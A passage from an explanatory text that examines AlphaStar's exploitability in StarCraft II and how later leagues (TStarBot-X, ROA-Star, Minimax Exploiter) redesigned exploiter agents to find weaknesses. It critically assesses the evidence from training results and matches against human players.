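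It is harder to tell how serious the weakness was. Huang and colleagues listed 11 wins and 3 losses for AlphaStar in Protoss mirror games against amateurs. If these were the final version's games on Battle.net, as seems likely from the numbers, it lost to the Cannon Rush in mirror games at most three times. A few losses show that the rush could work. But to put a lower bound on AlphaStar's exploitability, we would need the win rate of a player who used the rush every time, and we can't estimate that without knowing how often it failed.

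One of DeepMind's validation agents used a cannon rush, so the main agents had played test games against the strategy throughout training. But they did not learn from these games, and winning just over half of them was enough to pass. They could also pass by stopping only that agent's version of the rush, while a human can hide the Pylon somewhere else or start again when the first cannon is destroyed.

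According to DeepMind, Photon Cannon rushes were also popular early in the training of its earlier league, but agents later discarded them as too risky. If the same happened in the final league, its cannon rushes would have come mostly from snapshots of early, unskilled agents. Prioritised fictitious self-play almost never matches a main agent against opponents it always beats, so the main agents would have had little further practice against the rush, and none against a skilful one. Nobody has confirmed that this caused the losses.

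### Four units in every Zerg mirror game

*TStarBot-X*, the open-source study modelled on AlphaStar, also used the released replays to count the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built against human opponents. It found that the agent built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players, and added a few other kinds of unit against Terran and Protoss.

A Zerg player can produce all four from a Hatchery, the basic building every Zerg player starts with. Upgrading the Hatchery to a Lair gives access to more advanced units, including the flying Mutalisk and the Hydralisk, which can shoot Mutalisks down. The agent apparently never built any of these units in a mirror game.

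The agent could build them. Vinyals and colleagues reported that the supervised agents could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next. The main agents had also practised human strategies during league training. But on Battle.net they played without the strategy statistic z, so the Zerg agent may have learned several other styles that it never used. Play narrowed in a similar way when the *TStarBot-X* researchers ran a reduced version of AlphaStar's league with Zerg alone. The main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days.

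A narrow choice of units can let an opponent prepare a counter without scouting. It isn't necessarily a weakness, because knowing which units are coming doesn't help the opponent if the four are strong enough together. The agent can also still vary its timing and numbers. The unit counts don't show whether any human succeeded with such a counter. They also come from few games, since the final Zerg agent played only 30 in total against the three races, and *TStarBot-X* warned that they might reflect biases in AlphaStar's training. It suggested that variety is hard to maintain in Zerg mirror games, and that training all three races together may help.

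### What players noticed

Some players later realized they had probably played AlphaStar. One clue was that the opponent never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units. The Dutch streamer Lowko became suspicious when an opponent in a clearly lost position lifted its buildings into the air and dropped workers into Lowko's base to fight. He won the game and found more oddities in the replay.

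Korzekwa looked at replays that players had shared from such games and described several mistakes that skilled humans almost never make. The suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped their own units inside the base with their buildings. They crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy unit. They also stuck to a plan that was not working, which reminded him of the game MaNa had won. He concluded that the agents tended not to learn defences against this kind of trick, but he could not say whether more training would have helped.

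These observations are weaker evidence than the official replays. Players had guessed which accounts were AlphaStar, and they were more likely to share a strange game than an ordinary one. Korzekwa also wrote in September 2019, before DeepMind published its results, so some of the games may have involved the supervised or midpoint version. The suspected accounts had won about 90 to 95% of their early games.

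People could knowingly play the finished program at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. According to *Take That, Humans!*, visitors queued to play and lost badly. The losses fit the program's rating, but people queuing for a game had little chance to study their opponent's habits.

### The professionals' judgements

Professionals who knew AlphaStar well thought highly of it. After losing to it in December, TLO told DeepMind that its strength had surprised him and that it had used strategies he had not thought of. When DeepMind announced the final version, TLO praised its sense of when to fight or retreat. He thought that its control was excellent but no longer superhuman and that the games were fair.

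Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said that AlphaStar was as fast as the best players but had a style entirely its own, and that it made him wonder how much of the game professionals had really explored. If he was right, human opponents on Battle.net faced unfamiliar strategies with no chance to prepare. This would have helped AlphaStar in single games, but less against anyone who could play it repeatedly, because the finished network no longer learned from its games.

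DeepMind published these comments itself, and all three professionals had advised the project. TLO was also an author of its scientific article. They still had reservations about AlphaStar. TLO noted that, since DeepMind introduced the camera, AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he did several things at once. He meant this as a sign of fairness, because people have the same difficulty, but MaNa's raid had exposed a similar difficulty in the prototype. MaNa told DeepMind that the new limits made for compelling games, but that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

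## Why did the exploiters stop finding weaknesses?

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as the league trained, either because the main agents had become robust or because the exploiters could no longer find the remaining weaknesses. The losses to the Cannon Rush on Battle.net suggest some weaknesses remained. *TStarBot-X* noted that the main exploiters in DeepMind's published results rarely caught up with the main agents later in training, and argued that DeepMind should have used its computing power differently. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they rebuilt the league.

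Exploiters can fail to find weaknesses that exist. Outside StarCraft, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new exploiter, trained until it stopped improving, succeeded against a league-trained agent about 94% of the time. AlphaStar's exploiters had to stop training when their time ran out, even if they were still improving.

The time limit is one of several league features that could have weakened the exploiters' search for weaknesses. DeepMind did not publish separate tests of these features, so most of the evidence comes from other groups that built similar leagues.

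### One day to catch up

A main exploiter had at most 4 × 10⁹ steps, or about a day, before it saved a snapshot and reset to the supervised agent. This limit stayed the same while the main agents kept training. After two days, a main agent had about twice as much practice as an exploiter could get in one attempt. By the end of training, it had almost 50 times as much.

The skill gap between the supervised agents and the main agents also grew. According to Blizzard's rating model, the supervised Terran agent would beat the finished Terran main agent about once in 9,000 games, and the supervised Protoss agent would beat its counterpart less than once in 500,000. The model is unreliable for gaps this large, but an exploiter that plays at most about 2.5 million games can't learn much from so few wins. Timbers and colleagues thought their chess exploiter had failed for a similar reason.

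DeepMind dealt with this by letting a struggling exploiter practise against older snapshots of the main agents first. But these snapshots accumulated, and after 40 days there were about 80 of each main agent. An exploiter progressing from older snapshots to newer ones might spend most of its day learning to beat main agents from weeks earlier, using weaknesses that the current ones no longer have. This is an inference from the rules, since DeepMind did not report how the exploiters divided their time.

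*SCC* (Wang, Song et al., 2021) describes a StarCraft II program trained for 58 days in a league similar to AlphaStar's, using only Terran agents on one map. As the agents in the league became stronger and more numerous, exploiters that started from the supervised agent took longer to train. Under a fixed time limit like AlphaStar's, an exploiter that needs three days to find a weakness but gets only one will fail, even though the weakness exists.

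However, lack of time may not be the whole explanation. AlphaStar's league exploiters reset to the supervised agent every two days on average, but *TStarBot-X* pointed out that their performance kept improving throughout training. Agents that started from human play could therefore become strong within days. The comparison with main exploiters is imperfect, because the ratings measure results against the whole league, which is what league exploiters train for. Some league exploiters also trained for more than five days between resets. Giving main exploiters more time in an otherwise identical league would have been a better test.

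### Searching without a target

The exploiters were rewarded only for the result of a game, so they received one number for roughly 1,600 steps of play. This reward gave them no guidance about which strategy to try or which of the main agent's habits to attack. Huang and colleagues suggested that searching the whole strategy space without guidance became too difficult once the main agents were strong. This was a conjecture at the time, though they also tested exploiters with set targets.

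Wang and colleagues found that exploiters rewarded only for winning had a very hard time discovering attacks such as the reaper rush and carrying them out well. In a reaper rush, a Terran player attacks early with Reapers, which are fast, lightly armoured soldiers. People often use this strategy, and it is very effective when they execute it well.

To solve this, Wang and colleagues started each new exploiter as a copy of the current main agent and rewarded it for following a chosen strategy statistic z as well as for winning. They called this method agent branching. The exploiter began with all of the main agent's skill, so it no longer had to catch up. The new exploiters became much stronger, and the main agent learned to handle reaper rushes well, even against humans. But Wang and colleagues changed the starting point and the reward together and published no separate results for each,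 so we can't tell which mattered more.

They also found that when one copy of the main agent followed a given z and the other played freely, the first won between 35% and 65% of games, depending on the z. A win rate of 65% means that the freely playing agent has an exploitability of at least 0.3, even before any exploiter has trained. With the right z, the main agent could already beat a freely playing copy of itself, while an exploiter starting from the supervised agent would have to learn how to do so again. However, if the main agent has never learned to play a certain strategy well, its copy can't play it well either.

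An exploiter can also get more frequent feedback without being told which strategy to follow. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used the main agent's own judgement of how the game was going. In simplified form, the exploiter's reward at each step was

r′ = r − αγ max Q(s′, a), taking the maximum over the main agent's actions a

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next state of the game, and Q is the main agent's estimate of its result after taking action a. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α is a small weight. The exploiter earns more reward when the main agent's estimate is lower, so it gets feedback on its moves before the game ends.

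The researchers tested this in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, with leagues that contained only main agents and main exploiters. An exploiter succeeded when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent, and a new exploiter then started from a random network. In 24 hours, the league that rewarded exploiters using the main agent's judgement produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Leagues that instead rewarded exploiters for landing or avoiding hits produced 9 in their best runs, and a league with only the ordinary reward produced fewer. The best main agent trained with exploiters that used the main agent's judgement won 80% of its duels against the best one trained with ordinary exploiters.

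More successful exploiters did not always produce a better main agent, though. The main agent whose exploiters had learned to avoid hits won only 33% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, even though it had faced more successful exploiters. Exploiters that all find the same kind of weakness may do little to improve the main agent.

The new reward also didn't prevent the slowdown. In a longer test of over 100 hours, the league produced 16 successful exploiters with the new reward, compared with 13 with the ordinary reward. If the longer run started like the shorter ones, about two thirds of the 16 appeared in the first day. The main agent may have caused part of the delay, since each new exploiter had to wait until the main agent could beat the existing opponents.

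AlphaStar's main agents also estimated their chances of winning during training, so DeepMind could have tried something similar. But this feedback is least useful when the main agent overestimates its chances. If its estimate doesn't drop when the exploiter builds a hidden Pylon, for example, the exploiter gets no extra reward for building one. Bairamian and colleagues kept α small because they expected the main agent's estimates to be inaccurate. In Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on the estimates of an opponent that looked three moves ahead failed to learn and lost most of its games.

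### Staying close to human play

AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play and paid a penalty for departing from it, which made some strategies much easier to reach than others.

Suppose a trick requires five unusual choices and doesn't help until all five are in place. If the supervised agent makes each choice 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will play the whole trick about once in ten billion games. An exploiter with 2.5 million games is unlikely to play it even once. If it does, the penalty still discourages each of the five choices, and a single win may not outweigh that.

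This could explain why the exploiters missed tricks that people never use, but it doesn't explain the losses to the Cannon Rush. People often play that strategy, and DeepMind trained a validation agent to use it, so the human data clearly contained examples. The public games also provide little evidence about non-human tricks, because AlphaStar's opponents there were people. It is unclear whether the penalty restricted the search, because Vinyals and colleagues tested the penalty only on main agents.

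### Why easy attacks crowd out slow ones

Even among human strategies, nothing in an exploiter's training favours an unfamiliar one. Suppose an early rush wins 10% of games at first and would win 40% after half a day of practice, while an air attack wins 2% at first but would win 80% after three days. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins more often now, so the exploiter practises the rush and gradually stops building aircraft. After a day, it adds a mediocre rush to the league and starts again with the same two options.

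The exploiter may try another strategy once the main agents learn to stop the rush. But if the main agents have become much stronger in general, the air attack may hardly ever win at first either. The exploiter then has little to learn from, whichever strategy it tries.

Nobody has measured this effect in AlphaStar's exploiters, but researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent encountered a similar problem. *TStarBots* (2018) describes an early program that learned to beat all of StarCraft II's built-in computer players and preferred a Zergling Rush, an attack early in the game with cheap, fast Zerg units. It also beat Tencent's other program every time with this rush, but human players beat it consistently once they noticed its preference. The researchers suggested that its training opponents had been too similar to one another, and that simple exploration rarely reached advanced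 units because building them takes so many steps.

### Tencent's small copy of the league

After DeepMind published its results, Tencent tried to reproduce the league with much less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes what went wrong and how the researchers tried to fix it. They trained only Zerg agents, on one map, using 144 GPUs. Their neural network had 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

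The small copy's main agent improved steadily, but its range of strategies did not improve. In several separate attempts, it settled within a few days on either a Zergling Rush or a Roach Push, an early attack with tougher units. The exploiters should have prevented this by finding strategies that beat these attacks, but the whole league used few kinds of units and upgrades. The researchers guessed that the agents had not explored enough.

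At Tencent's training speed, giving the exploiters as many steps as in AlphaStar's league would have taken more than ten days per attempt. Each exploiter could then have finished at most five attempts in 57 days, which would have left the main agent with few different opponents. When the researchers shortened the attempts, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training continued.

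This supports the idea that a fixed time limit can make exploiters fail, but it doesn't show that the limit in AlphaStar's league was too short, and *TStarBot-X* gave no figures for different limits. Tencent's exploiters also started from a weaker supervised agent than AlphaStar's did. That agent sometimes lost to players in Platinum, a division below the one AlphaStar's supervised agent had reached. Training only one race probably reduced variety too, as the researchers noted.

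### Six different starting points

Tencent first changed where some exploiters started. The researchers took their ordinary supervised agent and trained six copies of it further, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy:

- Hydralisks, which shoot at both ground and air units
- Lurkers, which attack from underground
- Mutalisks, which fly
- the Nydus Network, which moves an army through tunnels
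- Tunneling Claws, an upgrade for Roaches that lets them move underground
- the worker rush, an attack with the workers a player has at the start

A specific exploiter started from one of these six agents and returned to it after each reset. A stronger penalty kept it close to that starting point. The penalty helped keep the six kinds of exploiters different from one another, although it might narrow an ordinary exploiter's search. Each kind could still discover new timings and ways of controlling its units.

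An exploiter that starts with Mutalisks doesn't have to discover them while a Zergling Rush is winning more games. But people had to choose the six strategies, so the method works best when they already have some idea of what the league is missing. *TStarBot-X* contradicts itself about whether specific exploiters were rewarded only for winning or also for following human strategies, which makes it harder to tell how much the starting points achieved on their own.

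### Exploiters that inherit

Tencent's other change let new exploiters start from earlier ones. An evolutionary exploiter trains against the main agent and saves a snapshot after a set period, or earlier if it wins more than 70% of games. The next exploiter starts from whichever earlier evolutionary exploiter now does best against the main agent, rather than from a model trained on human play. A promising strategy can therefore develop for much longer than one period.

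The disadvantage is that the new exploiters may all resemble the old one. In Tencent's trials, when the periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies entered the league in quick succession. This caused sudden changes in the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning.

An adaptive evolutionary exploiter can inherit only from the latest model in a branch, meaning one that no other exploiter has continued. That model must also currently win between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several models qualify, the exploiter inherits from the one closest to 50%. If none does, it returns to its original supervised agent.

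| Start of period | Latest model in each branch, with its win rate | New model | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0001 | Supervised agent |
| 2 | 0001, between 20% and 50% | 0002 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0002, above 50% | 0003 | Supervised agent |
| 4 | 0002, 48%; 0003, 40% | 0004 | 0002 |

At the start of period 2, model 0001 loses to the main agent more often than it wins but is close enough to be worth improving, so 0002 continues from it. By period 3, 0002 beats the main agent in more than half of their games. The main agent can now learn from playing 0002, and making 0002 even stronger would add little. Model 0001 can't be continued a second time, so 0003 starts again and may find a different strategy.

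During period 3, the main agent trains against the frozen 0002 and learns to beat it more often. The win rate of 0002 falls to 48%, which makes it eligible again. Model 0003 has reached 40%, but 0002 is closer to 50%, so 0004 inherits from 0002 and trains to beat the main agent's new defence. An ordinary evolutionary exploiter would also have continued from 0002 in period 3, so the separate branch that began with 0003 would not exist.

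This partly solves the problem of catching up. In Tencent's longest run, an exploiter could train for about 1.5 × 10⁸ steps before it had to save a snapshot. By the end, the main agent had trained for more than 200 times as long. An exploiter that started from human play each time would have had almost no chance of catching up, but a branch could build up skill over many periods.

The rule still depends on the first attempt reaching a win rate of 20%. If a strategy needs several days before it wins at all, the adaptive exploiter abandons it, just as AlphaStar's main exploiters would have. The specialised starting points make this less likely, but only for strategies that people chose.

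### What the repaired league achieved

The longest run lasted 57 days and used one main agent and eight exploiters. All eight followed the adaptive rule. Six began from the specialised agents and two from the ordinary supervised agent. Of those two, one trained against the main agent and the other against the whole league. The run produced 583 agents: 124 main agents, 452 exploiters and the 7 original supervised agents.

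Tencent's exploiters remained competitive throughout the eight weeks of training, even though each had only a quarter of the main agent's computing power for learning. On the last day, the main agent won more than half of its games against nearly every earlier agent in the league, but not against a few of the most recent exploiters. However, this main agent had trained for about a fifth as many steps as AlphaStar's, so keeping up with it may have been easier.

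The researchers also made two changes that did not involve exploiters. They wrote six rules for the main agent, such as building a Hydralisk Den or a Spire after seeing an enemy air unit, and penalised it for breaking them. From day 42 they also penalised agents for moving too far from their own previous snapshot during the first four minutes of a game. All types of agents became much stronger after the second change, so the new exploiters don't fully explain the final result.

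A week-long comparison tested the changes to the exploiters separately. The repaired league had the same total computing power as the copy of AlphaStar's league but no hand-written rules and no penalty based on previous snapshots. Its advantage over the copy in relative population performance (RPP) was larger for the main agents than for the whole league. Its exploiters also used a wider range of units, buildings and upgrades. Adding the six rules then improved RPP slightly, while adding the penalty improved it considerably.

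This test is the best evidence in *TStarBot-X* that more varied exploiters helped the main agent, but it barely tests inheritance. In the first week, the adaptive exploiters easily caught up with the main agent and returned to their supervised agents, so they behaved much like ordinary exploiters. Most of the improvement may have come from the six starting points. Comparing exploiters with and without inheritance late in training would have shown whether inheritance prevents the decline.

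The finished main agent also adapted to its opponents. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and against Lurkers it built more Overseers, which can detect hidden units. But the hand-written rules called for almost exactly these responses, so we can't tell how much of this behavior it learned from the exploiters.

Tencent invited four people to play against the main agent between days 47 and 57. Everyone played Zerg.

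| Player's rank | Usual race | Agent's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Protoss | 11–0 |
| Master | Protoss and Terran | 13–0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg | 7–0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg and Protoss | 4–1 |

The agent won 35 of 36 games, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that 24 of the games were against Master players who did not usually play Zerg. Only the other 12 were against Grandmasters playing a race they knew well. Unlike the finished AlphaStar, the agent could also see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera.

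The agent could win most of its games and still have a serious weakness. The Grandmaster who won one of five games against it could have had a true win rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. The players also had little time to learn the agent's habits, and in half the games it followed a randomly chosen human strategy, which made it harder to predict.

That Grandmaster said the agent was poor at multitasking and at dealing with an opponent who multitasked. MaNa had beaten AlphaStar's prototype by exploiting a similar weakness. Tencent's specialised exploiters each began with a particular unit or type of attack, and none had the specific task of dividing the main agent's attention.

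## Do exploiters aimed at neglected strategies make the agent more robust?

People had to choose the six starting points for the specialised exploiters in *TStarBot-X*. Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, automated the choice. Their program, ROA-Star (short for "robust and opponent-aware"), records which human strategies its main agent plays badly and trains exploiters to play those strategies well. Its main agent did far better against its hardest opponents than one trained in a copy of AlphaStar's league. How much of this came from aiming at neglected strategies is less clear. Professionals who played repeated games against the finished agent won nearly half of them.

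### A copy of AlphaStar's league

ROA-Star plays only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. Its league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, as AlphaStar's did for each race. Each agent used 64 GPUs and learned from about 11,000 steps a second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000.

Huang and colleagues wrote that ROA-Star needed orders of magnitude less computing than AlphaStar, but the gap seems smaller based on their own figures. ROA-Star's main agent trained for about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ steps in 50 days. Each of AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps, roughly four times as many, in a league with three times as many agents.

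As a baseline for ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league on the same hardware and trained it for ten days. Later in the run, the replica's exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent, while ROA-Star's league kept producing exploiters that were an even match for its main agent.

Ten days at this speed is about 9.5 × 10⁹ steps, or 5% of the training that DeepMind gave each main agent. ROA-Star allowed a main exploiter only 4 × 10⁸ steps per attempt, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the replica used ROA-Star's limit, its main agent finished with about 24 times as many steps as an exploiter could take in one attempt. AlphaStar's main agents would have reached that ratio after about 22 days. The replica's exploiters may therefore have declined sooner than DeepMind's did, and its main agent had much less training than the one that played on Battle.net.

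### Choosing what to attack

Huang and colleagues started from 120,938 recorded games between human Protoss players. They grouped games with similar build orders (the sequence of buildings and units a player makes) and sampled evenly from the groups to get 193 strategy statistics z. As in AlphaStar, the main agent practised following these in some of its games. For each z, the league kept running averages of the main agent's win rate and its execution deviation, which is how far its build order was from the one in z.

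An exploitative exploiter follows one z from the 10% (about 19 of 193) with which the main agent wins most often. It starts as a copy of the current main agent, so it does not have to catch up to the main agent's skill first. It keeps the same z until its next reset and can spend the whole attempt improving the details of one strong strategy, such as how it controls units in battle.

An explorative exploiter follows one of the neglected strategies, which are the 15% of z (about 29) with the highest execution deviation. Because the main agent has never learned to carry these out, the explorative exploiter starts from the supervised agent instead of a copy of the main agent.

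Each time a main exploiter or league exploiter was reset, it had a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 20% chance of training without a target, the way AlphaStar's exploiters did.

This addresses the problem of the agent that gives up Immortals because it plays them clumsily. Whenever the agent receives a z with Immortals in its build order, it will build something else and its execution deviation will rise, so the strategy will become a target without anyone having to notice that Immortals are missing.

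However, the main agent may also neglect a strategy because it is bad. Execution deviation does not distinguish bad strategies from good ones that the agent neglects, so some explorative exploiters probably used their attempts to perfect strategies that could never have won. All 193 targets came from human games, so a plan that no human had tried could not become a target, although targeted exploiters could still find new timings and new ways of fighting within the target strategies.

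### A reward that stops at the first mistake

AlphaStar's reward for following z would not have been enough to teach neglected strategies. The reward depends on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the one in z, and Huang and colleagues found that agents could earn most of it by making the common units in z, even if they left out the crucial ones.

One of the target build orders has 20 entries. The eleventh is a Dark Shrine, which lets a Protoss player make invisible fighters called Dark Templar. Two Dark Templar come later in the list. An agent that makes everything except these three entries has an edit distance of only 3, although it has left out the point of the strategy.

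Explorative exploiters instead earn a reward for each correct entry up to the first mistake, and nothing for the rest. In the example, the agent gets credit for the ten entries before the Dark Shrine and can earn more only by building the shrine.

An agent that almost never builds a Dark Shrine might still take a long time to discover this. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training, which in simplified form is

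L = −log π(action that makes the missing entry)

where π is the probability the agent gives to that action. Training reduces L, so it raises the probability directly, without waiting for the agent to try the action by chance. If the probability is 1%, L is 4.6, and if it is 50%, L is 0.7. The term does not apply to actions unrelated to production, so it does not interfere with how the agent learns to control its army.

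Together, the two changes let an exploiter learn a series of unusual choices one at a time.

Huang and colleagues tested this on six neglected build orders, training the exploiter for 4 × 10⁸ steps on each. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiter never learned to make the last entry in any build order. With the new reward and the extra term, it made the last entry in 50% to 80% of the games in which it had made all the earlier ones correctly. This shows that explorative exploiters could learn the strategies they were given, but it doesn't show that those strategies beat the main agent.

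### Predicting what the opponent is hiding

A main agent that has practised against an unusual attack still has to recognise it in time. AlphaStar rarely scouted well, and Huang and colleagues blamed this for its losses to the Cannon Rush. They therefore also gave ROA-Star's agents a way to predict the opponent's strategy.

They trained a separate network on human games to do this. It has an encoder, which summarises everything the agent has seen of the opponent in a short list of numbers h, and a decoder, which uses h to predict what the agent cannot see. The predictions cover how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies it is researching, and whether it is putting up important buildings away from its own base. Training minimised

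−E[log p(y | h)] + β KL(q(h | o) ‖ N(0, 1))

where o is what the agent has seen, q is the encoder, p is the decoder and y is the truth about the opponent. The first part penalises the network for giving a low probability to the truth. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep h close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets how much this matters. During league training the network stayed fixed, and all the agents received h as an extra input.

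The same network supplied a reward for scouting. Its cross-entropy H is a measure of how badly its predictions fit the truth. Every 30 seconds, an agent earned

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the predictions fit best. Suppose the network gives a 10% probability to a hidden building that the opponent really has. The agent sends a unit to look, and the probability rises to 90%. This part of H falls from 2.3 to 0.1, so the agent earns a reward of 2.2. It loses nothing if H rises, because predictions naturally get harder as a game goes on.

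Agents trained in this way found new enemy buildings sooner. Huang and colleagues also trained four opponents that each played a single strategy and compared main agents with and without opponent prediction after five days of training.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without prediction | Win rate with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templar from a hidden base | 50% | 56% |
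| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

The improvement against Stalkers is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller ones might be. In a related test, Huang and colleagues played 150 games against each of four such opponents, and at that sample size a difference of 6 points is only about one standard error. The agent with prediction also adapted its buildings more. Against the Stalkers, it was more likely to open with a Robotics Facility, which produces Immortals, and against the Dark Templar, it built more Photon Cannons, which can detect invisible units.

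The network learned only from human games and could not learn more during league training, so it may be least reliable against strategies that people never use.

### The ten-day comparison

After ten days, Huang and colleagues played the models from both leagues against one another, with 100 games for every pair.

| | AlphaStar replica | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
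| Main agent's worst win rate against any model | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |
| Diversity score of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The replica's main agent won about 70% of its games overall, but one model beat it 99 times in 100, so its exploitability was close to 1. ROA-Star's main agent had no comparable weakness against these opponents. Its 44% win rate against one of them may be due to chance. An agent playing 100 games against an equal opponent wins 44 or fewer about one time in seven, so at least one such result is likely among a dozen equal opponents. The leagues' schedules imply that there were more than 300 opponents.

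Huang and colleagues did not say which model beat the replica's main agent 99 times. If it was a specialised exploiter, the result would reveal a gap in the main agent's defences, but if it was one of ROA-Star's later main agents, it may have won because it was much better overall. The relative population performance (RPP) of 78% is ambiguous in the same way. It means that every agent in the replica's league lost at least 78% of its games to some model in ROA-Star's league, but that model could have been exploiting a specific weakness or playing better overall.

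The worst win rate also depends on which opponents are available. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning StarCraft II from recorded games, uses a similar measure and notes that a Nash equilibrium would maximise it if the opponents included every mixed strategy in the game. But every opponent here came from one of two leagues that learned from human play, so a strategy missing from both could not lower either score.

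Huang and colleagues had each exploiter play 100 games against the same opponent and recorded which units, buildings and technologies it made on average. They converted the distance d between two exploiters' records into a similarity, exp(−d/3), and used the determinant of the matrix of similarities as the diversity score. For two exploiters with similarity s, the score is 1 − s², which is zero if their records are identical and close to 1 if the records have little in common.

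ROA-Star's exploiters were more varied than the replica's, but by much less than the ratio of their scores, which was over a hundred, suggests. The score is a determinant, which works like a product with one factor for each exploiter. The more an exploiter resembles those already counted, the smaller its factor. If each league produced about 120 exploiters in ten days, as the schedules imply, the scores correspond to typical factors of 0.988 for ROA-Star and 0.949 for the replica. The ratio of the scores is so large because the difference between these factors compounds over all the exploiters.

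Exploiters can also differ in what they build without differing in which opponents they can beat. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compared a new method of building populations of policies with an older one that favours policies unlike the existing ones. The new method produced less exploitable populations in simplified poker and several versions of the card game Goofspiel. Adding a preference for variety to the new method helped most in the poker game, and the gains elsewhere were smaller or inconsistent. These games are tiny compared with StarCraft, but the results are a reason to trust win rates more than diversity scores.

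### How much came from the targets?

The full ROA-Star differs from the replica in both its exploiters and its opponent prediction. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues trained leagues with only some of the changes for five days each, then compared the main agents by each one's lowest win rate against any of the others.

| League | Main agent's worst win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar replica | 6% |
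| With exploiters that follow a random z | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and the scouting reward | 19% |
| With both kinds of targeted exploiter | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with targeted exploiters and opponent prediction | 50% |

Each change on its own appears to have helped, and targeted exploiters did better than ones that chose at random from the 193 strategies. The random exploiters followed a z in 80% of attempts and trained without one in the rest. In another league, 80% of the exploiters' attempts were explorative and none were exploitative, and the main agent had a higher Elo rating than the one in the league with random exploiters. Adding exploitative exploiters raised the rating again.

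These results fit the idea that neglected strategies make better targets, but the two groups also had different rewards. The random group learned with AlphaStar's reward, while the explorative exploiters had the reward that stops at the first mistake and the extra term for missing entries. The explorative exploiters might have done better because they learned their strategies properly, whichever strategies they had. Giving the random group the same reward would have settled the question. Each win rate also comes from only 100 games, so the gap between 12% and 21% could partly be luck.

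The jump to 50% is even harder to interpret, because much of it could come from ROA-Star's latest main agent simply being the strongest in the test. In that case, its hardest opponent would probably have been a slightly older version of itself, and it would have won about half of those games, while the other leagues' main agents had to play ROA-Star's. The jump may also show that the two improvements work much better together, which would make sense because an agent can only use a defence it has practised if it recognises the attack.

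ROA-Star's exploiters also seem to have found few decisive weaknesses over the full 50 days. While the main agent trained for 4.4 × 10¹⁰ steps, a main exploiter learning at the same speed could make about 110 attempts of the maximum length. It produced 113 snapshots, so nearly all its attempts must have lasted until the time limit or close to it, instead of ending early with a win rate above 70%. The main agent could still learn from evenly matched opponents, but, as with AlphaStar's exploiters, it remains uncertain whether the main agent had any large weakness left.

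### Twenty games against each professional

In Huang and colleagues' test of repeated play, the agent from day 50 played without z against three Protoss professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed.

Each player had two sessions of ten games, a week apart. They had three minutes between games and a longer break after every five, and could watch replays of their games during the breaks. Cyan chose a flat fee for each game, while Jieshi and MacSed chose a fee three times as high for a win as for a loss.

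The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that would fit the result.

| Player | World ranking among Protoss professionals | Agent's wins and losses | 95% interval for the agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 | 27% to 73% |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 | 36% to 81% |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 | 27% to 73% |
| All three | | 32–28 | 40% to 66% |

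Huang and colleagues concluded that the players had not found a strategy that could beat the agent consistently, but they had too few games to support this. The agent won 10 of 20 games against Jieshi, which does not rule out a true win rate of 27%. At that rate, its exploitability would be at least 0.46.

The intervals also assume a constant win rate, but the agent's win rate fell as the players learned. The agent was ahead of each player after five games, so it must have won at least three of them, and Jieshi and MacSed must each have won at least eight of the remaining 15. The overall record of 50% combines games from before and after they knew the agent, but exploitability depends on how well an opponent can do once they know it.

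Suppose the agent wins nine of the first 12 games, and the player then discovers a strategy that beats it nine times out of ten. The agent would win about one of the remaining eight games, for a final record of about 10–10. A player who finds a winning strategy late in the test could therefore finish with the same record as one who never finds one.

The players' later wins do not prove that they had found such a strategy either. They may have been about as good as the agent at ordinary StarCraft and needed a few games to get used to its play. They were also experimenting instead of repeating whatever worked best, which probably lost them some games.

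Many more games would give a clearer answer. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, won 946 of 1,147 ranked games, or 82.5%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. For ROA-Star, a margin of 5 points would have required nearly 400 games against one player, which would take about 64 hours at ten minutes a game.

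The agent also played herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional in the world, in two best-of-three matches. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. It won all 20 of its games against amateurs, and a video shows it scouting and stopping a Cannon Rush by one of the professionals. These results show that the agent was very strong and could stop an attack that had beaten AlphaStar at least once.

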